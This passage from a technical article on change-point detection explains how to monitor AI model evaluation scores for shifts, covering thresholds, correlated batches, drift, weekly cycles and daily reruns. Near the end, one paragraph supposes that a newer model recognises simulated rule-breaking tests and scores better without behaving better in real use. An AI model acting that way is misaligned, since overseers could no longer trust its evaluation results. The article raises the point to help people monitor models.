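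In the example, suppose the first 119 batches contain 24 failures and the last batch contains two. R is then 2.3 instead of 4.0, which is below the threshold of 3.1.

The likelihood ratio also shows that rare events provide little evidence of a shift. If the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% at the midpoint, the expected counts are 12 failures before and 24 after, which give R ≈ 2.0. For R to reach 3.1, the rate would have to rise to about 0.27%. Kaplan asks whether a rise in a model's misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. With 200 independent items a day and 60 days at the old rate, typical counts would give R = 3.1 after about two weeks at the new rate.

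R is still only approximately normal, so a threshold for rare failures needs its own justification. Walther proves that, for any one split of a stable record of independent, identically distributed items, the probability that R exceeds x is at most

(4 + 2x²) × exp(−x²/2).

This holds for every failure rate and every sample size. A Bonferroni correction for 119 splits gives a threshold of about 4.8. This threshold is guaranteed to be valid but is stricter than necessary, partly because the bound itself is loose. Walther's simulations suggest that a tighter bound holds, but nobody had proved it when the paper appeared.

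A permutation test gives a sharper threshold. If nothing changed and the items are exchangeable, the 26 failures in the example are equally likely to fall on any 26 of the 24,000 items. The team can reassign them at random thousands of times and set the threshold from the largest R in each run, as it would with simulated stable records. It doesn't need to know the failure rate, because every run has the same number of failures. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) includes permutation tests among its methods for setting thresholds.

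In a fixed suite, some items fail more often than others, so the team should shuffle each item's results across dates. If items within a batch are related, the team should shuffle whole batches, which preserves any dependence within a batch and requires only that the batches be exchangeable.

Other segmentation methods use the same likelihood. *Multiscale Change-Point Inference* (2013) uses local likelihood ratios for a family of distributions that includes the binomial and the Poisson. *Offline change point detection for binary data via regularization methods* (Prates, 2021) compares greedy binary segmentation with an exact search on simulated pass-or-fail data. The greedy method did better in one setting with 100 time points, and the two performed similarly with 200 and 500.

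### Graded scores and whole distributions

Many evaluations grade answers on a scale instead of passing or failing them. The average grade is bounded, so the theory for means applies after rescaling, but the average can stay the same when the distribution of grades changes. For example, if 20% of answers are graded 3, 60% are graded 4 and 20% are graded 5, and these shares later become 30%, 40% and 30%, the mean remains 4 even though poor answers have become 50% more common.

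Madrid Padilla, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal nonparametric change point detection and localization*, adapt binary segmentation to detect any change in the distribution. Their method allows several observations at each time, which suits batches of items. Let F̂₁(z) be the share of items before the split with a score of at most z, and F̂₂(z) the share after it. The new split statistic is

D(b) = √( N₁N₂ / (N₁ + N₂) ) × max over z of |F̂₁(z) − F̂₂(z)|.

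The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest gap between two such curves. In the example it is 0.10, because the share of grades of 3 or lower rises from 20% to 30%. With 200 items a day and a change at the midpoint of 120 batches, D(60) is about 7.7 without noise. The usual 5% limit for a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is 1.36, and searching over dates requires a somewhat higher limit. For pass-or-fail scores, D is the weighted split statistic given earlier.

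The recursion is the same as before, with D in place of C and a threshold τ. Madrid Padilla and colleagues prove that it is consistent if all items are independent, all items in a batch have the same distribution, batch sizes are comparable, and

κδ ≥ C × T^Θ, with Θ above 9/10 and at most 1.

Here κ is the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance across any change point, δ is still a number of batches, and C is a sufficiently large constant. Since κ can't exceed 1, the spacing must grow faster than T^(9/10), which is a stronger requirement than the T^(6/7) for changes in the mean.

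The exponent comes from the range of permitted thresholds. With m items in every batch, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the localisation error is at most ε = T^(7/2)/(δ³κ√m), and the threshold must satisfy

√(mε) < τ < κδ√(m/T).

The two limits serve the same purposes as in the proof for means. A suitable threshold exists only if κ³δ⁵√m exceeds T^(9/2), so for fixed κ and m, δ must exceed T^(9/10). Larger batches would relax the inequality slightly, but the stated condition does not depend on batch size.

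The wild version has a much weaker condition, which is that κ√(δm) exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of items. This is the same scaling as for pass rates. The length of the random intervals must also be limited. In one simulation with 1,000 time points and one observation at each, the estimated number of changes was off by an average of 4.3 for the plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov version, 1.5 for the wild version, and 11.0 for ordinary wild binary segmentation, which is designed for changes in the mean.

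The abstract of the paper's published version, *Optimal nonparametric change point analysis* (2021), presents a single near-optimal algorithm and doesn't mention plain binary segmentation. R-universe's *A Collection of Change-Point Detection Methods* still documents an R implementation of the plain method.

The theorem fits a team that draws a fresh random sample of items each day. A fixed suite doesn't meet its assumptions exactly, because the items differ in difficulty and so don't share one distribution. Shuffling each item's grades across dates gives a threshold that accounts for these differences.

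### Many metrics at once

A team may track accuracy, refusals, sycophancy and dozens of other measures, each with its own stream. Every stream adds another chance of a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the streams:

| Streams | Chance of any false alarm without correction, if independent | Corrected threshold | Fall at the midpoint that just reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
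| 1 | 5% | 3.1σ | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.8σ | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 99% | 4.4σ | 2.3 points |

Going from one stream to 100 raises the threshold by about 40%. The increase is modest because normal tails shrink so quickly. Walther and Perry point out that asymptotic theory does not capture such effects. Multiplying the number of tests by a fixed factor raises √(2 log n) by an amount that tends to zero as n grows, so a consistency theorem looks the same for one metric as for 100, even though the loss of power at realistic sample sizes is substantial.

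Averaging all the metrics into one score avoids the correction but dilutes a change in any one of them. If one of seven independent, equally noisy streams falls by two points at the midpoint, its own split statistic is 3.9σ, just above the corrected threshold of 3.7σ for seven streams. The same fall gives only 1.5σ in the average. Kaplan saw this in a preliminary experiment with fine-tuned models, where an overall score across seven dimensions of alignment didn't move although two dimensions shifted clearly. An average works better when every metric moves a little in the same direction.

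*evalci* offers two standard corrections that are less strict than dividing the 5% equally. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm but relaxes the limit for the remaining streams once the strongest result passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised, which may suit a team that can investigate several alarms and tolerate a few false ones. Both methods need a p-value for each stream, already adjusted for the search over dates.

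Metrics computed from the same answers are often correlated, which makes the equal division stricter than necessary. Shuffling whole batches, with each batch's metrics kept together, preserves the correlation and gives a single threshold for the largest statistic across all streams. For streams of rare failures, this calculation should use R instead of the difference in means, whose occasional extreme values would raise the threshold for every other metric.

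## Correlated batches, gradual drift and changing inputs

The thresholds so far assume that batches are independent, and the examples assume that the mean jumps between flat levels. Real data can break both assumptions. A serving fault that lasts two days lowers two neighbouring scores, and a news event can fill a deployment log with similar questions for a week.

### Noise that carries over

Suppose each batch's noise contains 0.3 of the previous batch's noise plus a fresh random part wₜ:

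εₜ = 0.3εₜ₋₁ + wₜ.

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. Batches h days apart have correlation 0.3^h, so the average of n batches, when n is large, has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2(0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + …)) = (σ²/n) × 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.86σ²/n.

The *long-run variance* is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances, which here is 1.86σ². The split statistic compares two long averages, so its standard deviation is about the square root of this, 1.36σ. A threshold of 3.09σ therefore acts as one of 2.27σ would with independent batches. Binary segmentation would then report a false change in more than a quarter of stable 120-batch records, instead of about 5%.

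| Carry-over | Long-run standard deviation | A threshold of 3.09σ acts like | Fall at the midpoint that reaches a corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ | 3.09 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1.11σ | 2.80 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.36σ | 2.27 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.73σ | 1.79 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.38σ | 1.30 | 3.8 |

Estimating σ from successive differences makes the problem worse. With a carry-over of 0.3, the estimate is only 0.84σ, which lowers the effective threshold to 1.9. Nearly half of all stable records would exceed that.

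To set the threshold, the team can shuffle blocks of consecutive batches, such as a week's worth at a time. Shuffling individual batches doesn't help, because it destroys the correlation. The team can also simulate stable records with the estimated carry-over, but that estimate is rough. With 120 batches, an estimate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.09, so the long-run standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1σ to 1.7σ.

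### Why undetected changes spoil the estimate

An undetected change looks like strong correlation. In the example where the pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.74 after batch 60, nearly all the early scores lie above the overall mean and nearly all the late ones lie below it, so neighbouring scores appear to have a correlation of about 0.5 even if the noise is independent.

A common type of estimator adds up the first few autocovariances with weights that decline to zero. With 20 autocovariances, it would estimate the long-run standard deviation at about 4.5σ instead of σ. The split statistic of 11.6σ is only 2.6 times as large, so the algorithm would miss a change that is obvious on a chart. A larger drop in the pass rate wouldn't help, because it raises both the statistic and the estimate, and their ratio levels off at about 2.6.

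Many estimators also use the data to choose how many autocovariances to include. A larger shift makes the data look more correlated, so these estimators include more terms, which inflates the estimate further. In *Spectral Density Bandwidth Choice*, Crainiceanu and Vogelsang identify this as an important reason why some tests for a shift in mean, including the CUSUM test, can lose power as the shift grows.

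Fitting an autoregressive model has a similar weakness. Cho and Fryzlewicz (2020) explain in *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* that a model fitted without the changes accounts for them by overstating the carry-over. In their experiments, a model with no changes then often scored better on the Schwarz criterion than one with the correct set. They add that the usual estimators of long-run variance tend to give values that are too low even in stable records, and can give negative values when the true value is small.

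McGonigle and Cho (2022, *Robust multiscale estimation of time-average variance for time series segmentation*) compare neighbouring blocks of batches to reduce the effect of unknown changes on the variance estimate. They average each block of G batches to get means B₁, B₂ and so on, and compute G(Bⱼ − Bⱼ₋₁)²/2 for each neighbouring pair. When nothing changes, the average of these values approximates the variance that matters for stretches of about 2G batches. With G = 5, a 120-batch record has 23 pairs, and a single change affects at most two of them. If the six-point fall lands on a block boundary, one value is about eleven times its normal size and would inflate a plain average by nearly half. The method therefore uses a robust average, which limits the influence of extreme values.

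Their estimate also varies with the length of the stretch. With a carry-over of 0.3, the relevant standard deviation is 1.27σ for averages of five batches and 1.36σ for long ones. This difference is minor, but it becomes serious in their more extreme examples. When the carry-over is 0.9, scaling by the long-run variance hides both changes in a simulated series, because short averages vary much less than the long-run variance implies. When each score tends to reverse the previous one, the same scaling produces many false changes. Plain binary segmentation mostly compares long stretches, so a single corrected value works reasonably well, but wild binary segmentation and moving sums need a value that depends on length.

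### What is proved for dependent scores

Cho and Kirch note that the theory for binary segmentation's main extensions concentrates on uncorrelated data. For the plain algorithm, the closest result to what a monitoring team needs is in Rice and Zhang (2020), in *Consistency of binary segmentation for multiple change point estimation with functional data*. Functional data are observations that are whole curves, but the theorem also holds for single numbers and for short lists of numbers, such as several metrics from one batch. Its conditions are:

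- The noise is a stationary weighted sum of past random shocks, and the weights shrink at least geometrically. The autoregressive example above qualifies.
- Large deviations may be more common than under a normal distribution, but their probability must still fall exponentially.
- Every jump exceeds some fixed size, and the means stay bounded.
- The spacing is at least of the order T^(1−ω), with ω below 1/8.
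- The threshold lies between T^(3/8+e) and T^(1/2−ω−e) for some small positive e.

The algorithm then finds the right number of changes with probability tending to one, and places each within T^(5/8+ω) × log T batches of its true position.

The spacing must therefore grow faster than T^(7/8), slightly more than the T^(6/7) that the corrected theory requires for independent normal noise. At T = 365 these powers are about 175 and 157. With ω = 0 and T = 120, the formula for the localisation bound gives 95 batches, so the bound is uninformative for a record this short.

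Rice and Zhang's theorem doesn't require the analyst to know the long-run variance. Short-lived correlation multiplies the noise by a constant, and a threshold that grows as a power of T eventually exceeds any constant multiple of the noise. But with only 120 batches, the constant matters a lot. If scores are measured in units of σ, the lower limit on the threshold, T^(3/8), is about 6σ. A fall at the midpoint must be 3.1 points to reach that limit, compared with 2.2 points to reach the threshold corrected for a carry-over of 0.3. The theorem supports the claim that modest correlation doesn't destroy consistency, but it doesn't justify leaving the usual threshold unadjusted.

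*Change Point Detection in the Mean of High-Dimensional Time Series Data* (2019) proves consistency for the same kind of recursion when many correlated series are observed together over time. It uses a different test statistic, so the result doesn't transfer to the split statistic for a single pass rate.

Cho and Fryzlewicz's own theorem covers a more elaborate method, which searches many intervals for candidate changes and sorts them by the size of their split statistics. Real changes should have much larger statistics than fluctuations in the noise, so the method considers only sets containing every candidate above a large gap in the sorted list. It starts with the largest set and moves to smaller ones, checking at each step whether the extra changes improve the fit enough. To avoid overstating the carry-over, it estimates the autoregressive model with the extra changes included and uses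 the same estimates for the fit without them.

The full method is consistent if the number of changes is fixed, each level lasts for at least a fixed fraction of the record, and the noise follows an autoregressive model of finite order. In simulations with 1,000 stable series and a carry-over of 0.9, it reported no false changes, while a rival method designed for this kind of noise reported them in more than half of the series. But when similar series contained 15 real changes, the full method found the right number in only 32% and too few in about half.

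If scores can depend on one another in arbitrary ways, the problem can't be solved in its usual form. A process is *stationary* if its behaviour doesn't depend on when you start observing it, and *ergodic* if long-run frequencies in a single record converge to the true probabilities. Khaleghi and Ryabko, in *Locating Changes in Highly Dependent Data with Unknown Number of Change Points*, assume only that the scores between changes come from processes with both properties. Under that assumption, it is provably impossible to estimate the number of changes, even if there is at most one. Roughly speaking, a stationary process can stay at one level for so long that its next move looks like a lasting change.

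They settle for a ranked list of candidate changes. The user supplies λ, a lower bound on the spacing between changes as a fraction of the record's length T. Their algorithm divides the record twice, from different starting points, into segments of length λT/3. It looks for a change in each segment and scores the segment by how much the patterns in its two halves differ. It then lists the candidates from the highest score down, dropping any close to one already chosen. If there are k real changes, the first k entries converge to their locations as fractions of the record's length, but the list doesn't show how many changes are real.

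| Result | Method | Dependence between batches | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Zhang | Plain binary segmentation | Fades at least geometrically | Spacing above T^(7/8); number estimated |
| Cho and Fryzlewicz | Many intervals, then autoregressive model selection | Autoregressive, of finite order | Fixed number; spacing proportional to T; number estimated |
| Khaleghi and Ryabko | Ranked candidates from two sets of segments | Any stationary ergodic process | Lower bound on spacing known; number not estimated |

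### Steady decline

None of these theorems applies if the mean drifts. Suppose the pass rate falls linearly from 0.80 to 0.68 over 120 batches, perhaps because a fixed set of reference documents is slowly becoming outdated. Wherever the line is split, the means on the two sides differ by half the total decline, so the split statistic is largest at the midpoint, where its scaling factor is largest. Without noise, the statistic at batch 60 is 11.6σ. Each half falls by six points and gives 4.1σ at its midpoint. The quarters give only 1.5σ, so the search stops.

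The algorithm has reported changes at batches 30, 60 and 90, but nothing unusual happened on those days. If the team had begun recording a month later, the dates would have moved. Noise can move them as well. With a decline of six points instead of 12, the algorithm typically reports one change. The statistic is 5.8σ at batch 60 and 5.5σ at batches 40 and 80, so noise could easily put the reported date anywhere between batches 40 and 80. An auditor who matched that date to the nearest release would blame the release without good reason.

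To check whether a change was sudden, the team should fit a straight line as well as a step and compare how much each reduces the sum of squared errors. For the gradual six-point decline, the line reduces it by about 45σ² and the best single step by 34σ². For a sudden six-point fall at the midpoint, the step reduces it by 135σ² and the line by 101σ². In each case the wrong shape achieves about three-quarters of the reduction that the right one does, so a highly significant step is poor evidence that the change was sudden.

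If the rate of decline changes from time to time, the analyst can look for changes in slope. Ordinary binary segmentation can then report a false change in the middle of a flat stretch, as described earlier. Once the recursion has finished and found the real changes on either side, Fryzlewicz's look-ahead version retests the false one using only the data between them, and discards it if the statistic no longer exceeds the threshold. Fryzlewicz proves that this version is consistent for continuous signals made of straight lines, so the proof doesn't cover a stream that both drifts and jumps.

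### Weekly cycles

In a deployment log, weekend users may ask different questions from weekday users. Suppose the pass rate is 0.80 from Monday to Friday and 0.70 at weekends. Long averages contain weekdays and weekends in nearly the same proportions, so the cycle mostly doesn't affect plain binary segmentation, but the algorithm can report a false change near the ends of the record. If the record starts on a Saturday, the split after the first weekend has a statistic of 3.6σ, and the algorithm will probably report a change there.

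Scanning every interval gives worse results. Comparing five weekdays with the weekend after them gives 4.2σ without noise, close to the 4.4σ threshold. A 120-day record has about 17 weekends, each with a fall and a recovery, so noise will push several of these comparisons over the threshold. The method then reports a series of steps down and up that follows the calendar. Subtracting the average score for each day of the week removes this pattern. A lasting fall remains visible because it lowers scores on every day alike.

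There is less reason to expect a cycle when the same model answers the same questions every day, but a provider might use less computation per answer when its servers are busy. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for signs of this in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. From August to October 2025, they gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours. They found no overall drift, but reported daily and weekly cycles that accounted for about 20% of the variance and moved the score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1.

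The study's figures are hard to reconcile with a cycle of that size. A single answer's score had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10 ≈ 0.0068 if time made no difference. Dividing the reported strengths of the rhythms by their 20% share implies nearly the same total variance for the averages, about 0.0069. The significance test also allowed a 5% chance of error at each of about 87 frequencies, which would produce roughly four significant rhythms by chance, compared with the six the study found.

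*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger data set of 50,173 timestamped answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, collected between March and May 2026. After accounting for the question and the means of access, it found that the hour of day explained less than 0.11% of the variance in correctness and the day of the week less than 0.04%. In the running example, a day-of-week effect that explained 0.04% of the variance between items would add variation with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points to the daily pass rate, compared with 2.8 from batch noise. In a smaller test, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend but performed about as well as on other days.

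In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 fixed tests on 16 models over two weeks in August 2026, most of them daily. Scores showed no consistent trend but fluctuated enough to change the models' ranking. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release, though sampling noise could produce the same pattern. The two leading models averaged 73% and 72%, while the noise in a single day's score over 100 tests can be as large as 4.4 points. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, but they took only the text-based tests, about a third of the total, so their scores would be noisier anyway.

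### Model, inputs or grader

Even a sudden, correctly dated change may come from the inputs rather than the model. Suppose a log contains two kinds of request, with pass rates of 0.90 and 0.50, in proportions of 75% and 25%. The overall pass rate is 0.80. If the proportions become 60% and 40%, the overall rate falls to 0.74 even though the model is the same. This is the same six-point fall as in the earlier examples.

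Changes in real users' prompts can greatly reduce a model's performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained 81 models and tested them in 192 settings where the prompts came from a later period, another group of users or another region. Moderate shifts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%. They consider models built for a narrow domain or group of users especially vulnerable, so the figure may not apply to a general-purpose assistant.

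A fixed suite avoids this problem. For a log, the team can *reweight* by calculating the pass rate for each kind of request and combining the rates in the original proportions. In the example, 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 gives 0.80 again, so the apparent fall disappears. The reweighted score gets noisy if one kind of request becomes rare. If only ten of the day's 200 items are of the harder kind, its standard deviation is 4.3 points, compared with 2.5 when there were 50. The score also still falls if users start asking harder questions of the same kind, because reweighting only corrects for changes in the mix of kinds.

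Running a *frozen reference model* on the same inputs covers some of those cases. The team keeps a copy of an open-weight model on its own hardware, gives it each day's items, grades both sets of answers in the same way and tracks the difference in pass rates. Harder questions should lower both scores. If both batch scores have standard deviation σ and their correlation is r, the difference has standard deviation σ√(2 − 2r). This makes it as noisy as the original score at r = 0.5 and 41% noisier at r = 0. The comparison fails when a new kind of request affects the two models differently, for instance because the reference model could never handle it. Timing can also matter if both models depend on the same live data or tools. In their comparison of access methods, Wang and colleagues held each prompt until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds.

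Checking the grader is easier, because old outputs don't change. The team can store a sample of graded outputs and regrade them with every batch. If their scores move, the grader has changed. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT graded the same eight Gemini outputs under three versions of the grading instructions. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. Eight outputs are too few to show much about how often this happens, but the paper's advice to fix the grader's version and not pool scores across versions is sensible. When a provider retires the grading model, the team can regrade the stored history with its replacement, so that a single grader produces the whole series.

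| Comparison | What it controls for | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Changing questions | A new grader or harness; a model that behaves differently under test |
| Reweighted log | A changing mix of known request types | Harder questions within a type; new types; a new grader |
| Frozen reference model | Inputs and graders that affect both models alike | Inputs or graders that affect them differently |
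| Regraded old outputs | Model and inputs, since both stay the same | Stored outputs that no longer resemble current ones |

These comparisons work best together. If the log score falls while the scores on the fixed suite and the regraded outputs stay level, the most likely cause is a change in the inputs. If the fixed suite score falls too but the regraded scores don't, the cause is probably the model or the software around it.

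A steady score on a fixed suite is weaker evidence, because the suite may not test the product people use. Wang and colleagues found that models scored on average 3.4 points higher through the API, which most evaluations use, than through the corresponding chat product. A change to the chat product alone would not affect scores from a suite run through the API.

The model may also recognise the test. Suppose a fixed suite measures how often a model breaks rules in simulated scenarios, and a newer model is better at telling these scenarios from real use. The newer model could score better even if it behaved no better in real use. Binary segmentation might correctly date the improvement in scores to the switch between models, but the team couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the newer model behaves better or is just better at recognising tests. To investigate, the team needs scores from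 real use, which require reweighting or a reference model.

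## Rerunning the analysis after every batch

A team on duty will want to repeat the analysis every morning, and this requires a higher threshold than analysing a complete record once.

### Why false alarms accumulate

For a record of length T, Fryzlewicz's consistency theorem bounds the probability of a wrong result by C₁/T, so the bound shrinks as the record grows. But a team that reruns the analysis after every batch needs a bound on the chance that any of the results is wrong. Adding up the individual bounds doesn't provide one, because the sum of C₁/T over all T is infinite.

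With a fixed threshold, a false alarm is certain if monitoring never stops. One of the splits tested each day compares the newest batch with the average of all earlier ones. If the scores are independent and normal and nothing has changed, these daily comparisons are independent of one another. Each exceeds 3.09σ with probability 0.2%, so the chance of n days without an alarm is at most 0.998ⁿ, which tends to zero.

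Testing only this split raises a false alarm in 21% of stable records within 120 batches and in 52% within a year. Searching every split raises those rates to roughly 50% and 90%. A single analysis of 120 batches with the same threshold has a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

Econometricians met the same problem when they began checking whether old forecasting relationships still held. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, trace it to the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the average of n independent scores repeatedly strays from its true mean by about √(2 log log n) standard errors. That quantity grows very slowly, but it eventually passes any fixed limit. If someone repeats a test designed for a single use whenever new data arrive, it will therefore eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one.

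Recomputing the usual threshold σ√(2 log t) each morning makes matters worse at the start. At batch 10 the threshold is only 2.1σ, and by then testing the split just before the newest batch each day would have raised a false alarm in more than half of stable records. Later the threshold rises too slowly to keep the sum of the daily false-alarm chances from that split finite, since each day's chance shrinks only roughly as 1/(t√(log t)).

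### A threshold that grows fast enough

A valid rule needs daily error probabilities with a finite sum. Let α be the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm, and at batch t compare the largest split statistic with

ζₜ = σ√(2 log(t³/α)).

Suppose the noise is independent and normal with known σ. The proof then takes three steps:

1. At any one split, noise exceeds ζₜ with probability at most exp(−ζₜ²/2σ²) = α/t³.
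2. There are t − 1 splits at batch t, so the chance that any of them exceeds ζₜ is less than α/t².
3. The sum of 1/t² over t = 2, 3, 4 and so on is π²/6 − 1 ≈ 0.645, so the total false-alarm probability is below 0.645α.

Adding up the probabilities gives a valid bound even when events overlap, so these comparisons can share data. Counting the t − 1 splits exactly lowers the total to 0.443α, which leaves room for the extra factor of 2 in the sub-Gaussian tail bound. The rule therefore also works for independent bounded scores if s replaces σ.

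Suppose the pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.74 after batch 60. Without noise, the statistic at the true split grows as follows:

| New batches since the fall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split statistic, in units of σ | 2.10 | 2.95 | 3.59 | 4.11 | 4.56 | 4.95 | 5.31 | 5.64 |

With α = 0.05, the growing threshold is 5.54σ at batch 61 and 5.60σ at batch 68, so the statistic crosses it after eight new batches. It would cross the fixed threshold of 3.09σ after three. The growing threshold delays detection by five days, but its guarantee holds however long the monitoring continues.

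This rule covers only the search of the whole record, which produces the first split. To cover the rest of the recursion, the analyst can replace t³ with t⁴. Segments that end at batch t add t(t − 1)/2 new pairs of a start and a split. Segments that end earlier were already tested against a lower threshold, so they add nothing to the total, which is again below α. The six-point fall now takes 11 batches to detect.

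Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, analyse the same daily search for sub-Gaussian scores. Their threshold of 2^(3/2) × σ√(log(t/α)) also keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α. If we take σ as the standard deviation, the threshold is 7.6σ at batch 68, and detecting the six-point fall takes about 17 batches. This threshold is far stricter than necessary for normal noise, where the actual false-alarm probability with α = 0.05 is below one in a million. Yu and colleagues didn't try to optimise the constant, and they recommend setting the threshold by simulation when data from the stable period are available.

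Their main contribution is a bound on the delay. Let Δ be the number of batches before the change. If κ²Δ/σ² exceeds a large enough constant times log(Δ/α), then with probability at least 1 − α the alarm comes after the change and within a constant times

σ² log(Δ/α) / κ²

batches of it. This has nearly the same form as the localisation error of the best offline methods, σ² log T/κ². In terms of rates, then, repeated analysis costs almost nothing, although in the running example it costs several days.

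No method can avoid some delay. Yu and colleagues prove that, for small enough α, any rule with at most probability α of ever raising a false alarm has an expected delay of at least σ² log(1/α)/(4κ²) for small jumps. With α = 0.001, a one-point fall takes at least 14 batches on average to detect.

A small change may never trigger an alarm. If the pass rate falls by two points after batch 60, the noise-free statistic can't exceed κ√60 ≈ 5.5σ however long the new level lasts, because there are only 60 batches from which to estimate the old level. The growing threshold is already slightly higher than that. Yu and colleagues observe that the chance of detecting a change is greatest soon after it happens and then declines. A single offline analysis at batch 120, with a threshold of 3.09σ, would find the same fall in about four out of five records.

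The proof fails when batches are correlated. With the carry-over of 0.3 from the previous section, comparisons of long averages have a standard deviation of 1.36σ, so the error bounds in the third step no longer have a finite sum. Multiplying the threshold by 1.36 restores the margin for long averages, but detecting the six-point fall then takes 17 batches instead of eight.

### Which false-alarm guarantee to ask for

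A guarantee for all future time is stricter than most teams need. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) distinguishes it from two alternatives. A team can limit the probability of a false alarm up to a planned horizon, or it can require only a long *average run length*, which is the expected time to a false alarm on a stable stream.

A detector with an average run length of 365 daily batches can easily raise a false alarm within a year. If each day has an independent 1/365 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 8% in the first month and 63% in the first year. Song lists confusing these two guarantees as a common pitfall, along with reusing an offline test at each time point. The average run length is still convenient for planning, since a company with 100 such streams can expect about two false alarms a week and staff its investigations accordingly.

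If the number of batches is fixed in advance, a constant threshold is enough, and the team can set it by simulation. The team generates records of that length with no shift, reruns the analysis after every batch, and chooses the threshold that the test statistic exceeds at any point in only 5% of them. For a year of daily batches, this threshold is about 4.2σ. The analysis then detects the six-point fall after five batches, compared with eight under the guarantee without a time limit.

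The unlimited guarantee makes late changes the hardest to detect. The daily error probabilities must have a finite sum, so they have to shrink, and a change in the third year needs stronger evidence than the same change in the first month. The growing threshold given above also uses up most of α very early. After batch 60, less than 2% of α remains, so for α = 0.05 the probability of any later false alarm is below 0.1%.

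A team that treats the first 60 batches as a baseline and raises no alarms during them can use this allowance on later batches instead, by replacing α with 60α in the formula. The total stays below α because the sum of 1/t² over all t above 60 is less than 1/60. The threshold at batch 66 drops to 4.8σ, and the six-point fall takes six batches to detect. The team needs to check the baseline period separately, since an undetected change there would spoil the comparison.

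Two recent papers study the middle ground. Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, assume that monitoring will end at a time not given to the detector. They use a version of Page's CUSUM chart whose threshold grows logarithmically with time. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) covers a method that requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and gives an upper bound on the delay. With a growing threshold, this bound increases more slowly than the time before the change. The paper also notes that, for any method of this kind, if 5% of streams raise an alarm before the change, at most 95% can raise their first alarm correctly after it.

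### The end of the record

The spacing condition in the consistency theorem also applies to the final segment, which runs from the last change to the end of the record. When a change first appears, this segment is only one batch long, so for some time the theorem doesn't guarantee that the change will be found. In the theorem's limit, the guarantee never covers a change that happened a fixed number of batches ago, because the required spacing grows with T.

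Methods that search short intervals have weaker spacing conditions, but these conditions also apply to the last segment. Yu and colleagues' online theorem contains a similar exception. If monitoring stops too soon after the latest change, the list of detected changes may omit it, because the few batches since then may not contain enough evidence.

A morning report of "no change" is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed in the last few days. The team can calculate how large a recent fall could have gone unnoticed. The table assumes 60 stable batches before the fall and gives the size of fall at which the noise-free statistic reaches each threshold. The analysis would still miss a fall of that size about half the time.

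| Batches since the fall | Single analysis, 3.09σ | Daily analysis for a year, 4.2σ | No time limit, growing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 points | 12.0 points | 15.8 points |
| 3 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

For a suspected change, the team can shorten the wait by testing more items each day.

### Changes that move or vanish

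Binary segmentation recomputes every split each time new data arrive. A change reported yesterday may have a different date today or be missing. Engineers have observed this when segmenting software performance tests.

One bad batch can make the analysis briefly report a false change. If batch 100 scores 3.3σ below normal, a split just before it gives a statistic of 3.3σ that morning. After three normal batches, the same split gives only 1.6σ, and the change correctly disappears from the report.

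Real changes can also disappear from later reports. The five-batch dip described earlier is detectable on the day of the rollback, but masking hides it as normal batches follow. A team that keeps only the latest report would lose its record of a real incident about ten days after fixing it.

The reported date can move between runs when a change happens in stages, as in the earlier example of a fall to 0.77 after batch 55 and to 0.74 after batch 65. At batch 70, the noise-free statistic is 4.9σ at the first fall and 4.2σ at the second, so the algorithm will tend to report batch 55. By batch 120 the two are equal, and noise determines which date the algorithm finds first. If the smaller remaining step stays below the threshold, two reports can each give only one date, ten days apart, and lead an auditor to different releases.

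Some simple rules limit this problem:

- The team keeps a permanent log of alarms, recording for each one the day, the data, the threshold and the estimated date. It may mark an alarm as false later, but doesn't delete it.
- A reported date stays provisional until a set number of batches have followed it, say 20. After that the team freezes it.
- Later analyses treat a frozen change as the start of the record and search only the batches after it.

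Twenty batches after the change are enough to estimate the new level to within about 0.22σ. Waiting much longer improves the estimated date of the change only a little, because most of the information about it comes from the batches closest to the change.

Freezing also protects against masking. Once the team has frozen the start of the five-batch dip, the next search begins with five low batches followed by normal ones. The recovery reaches 3.09σ after four normal batches.

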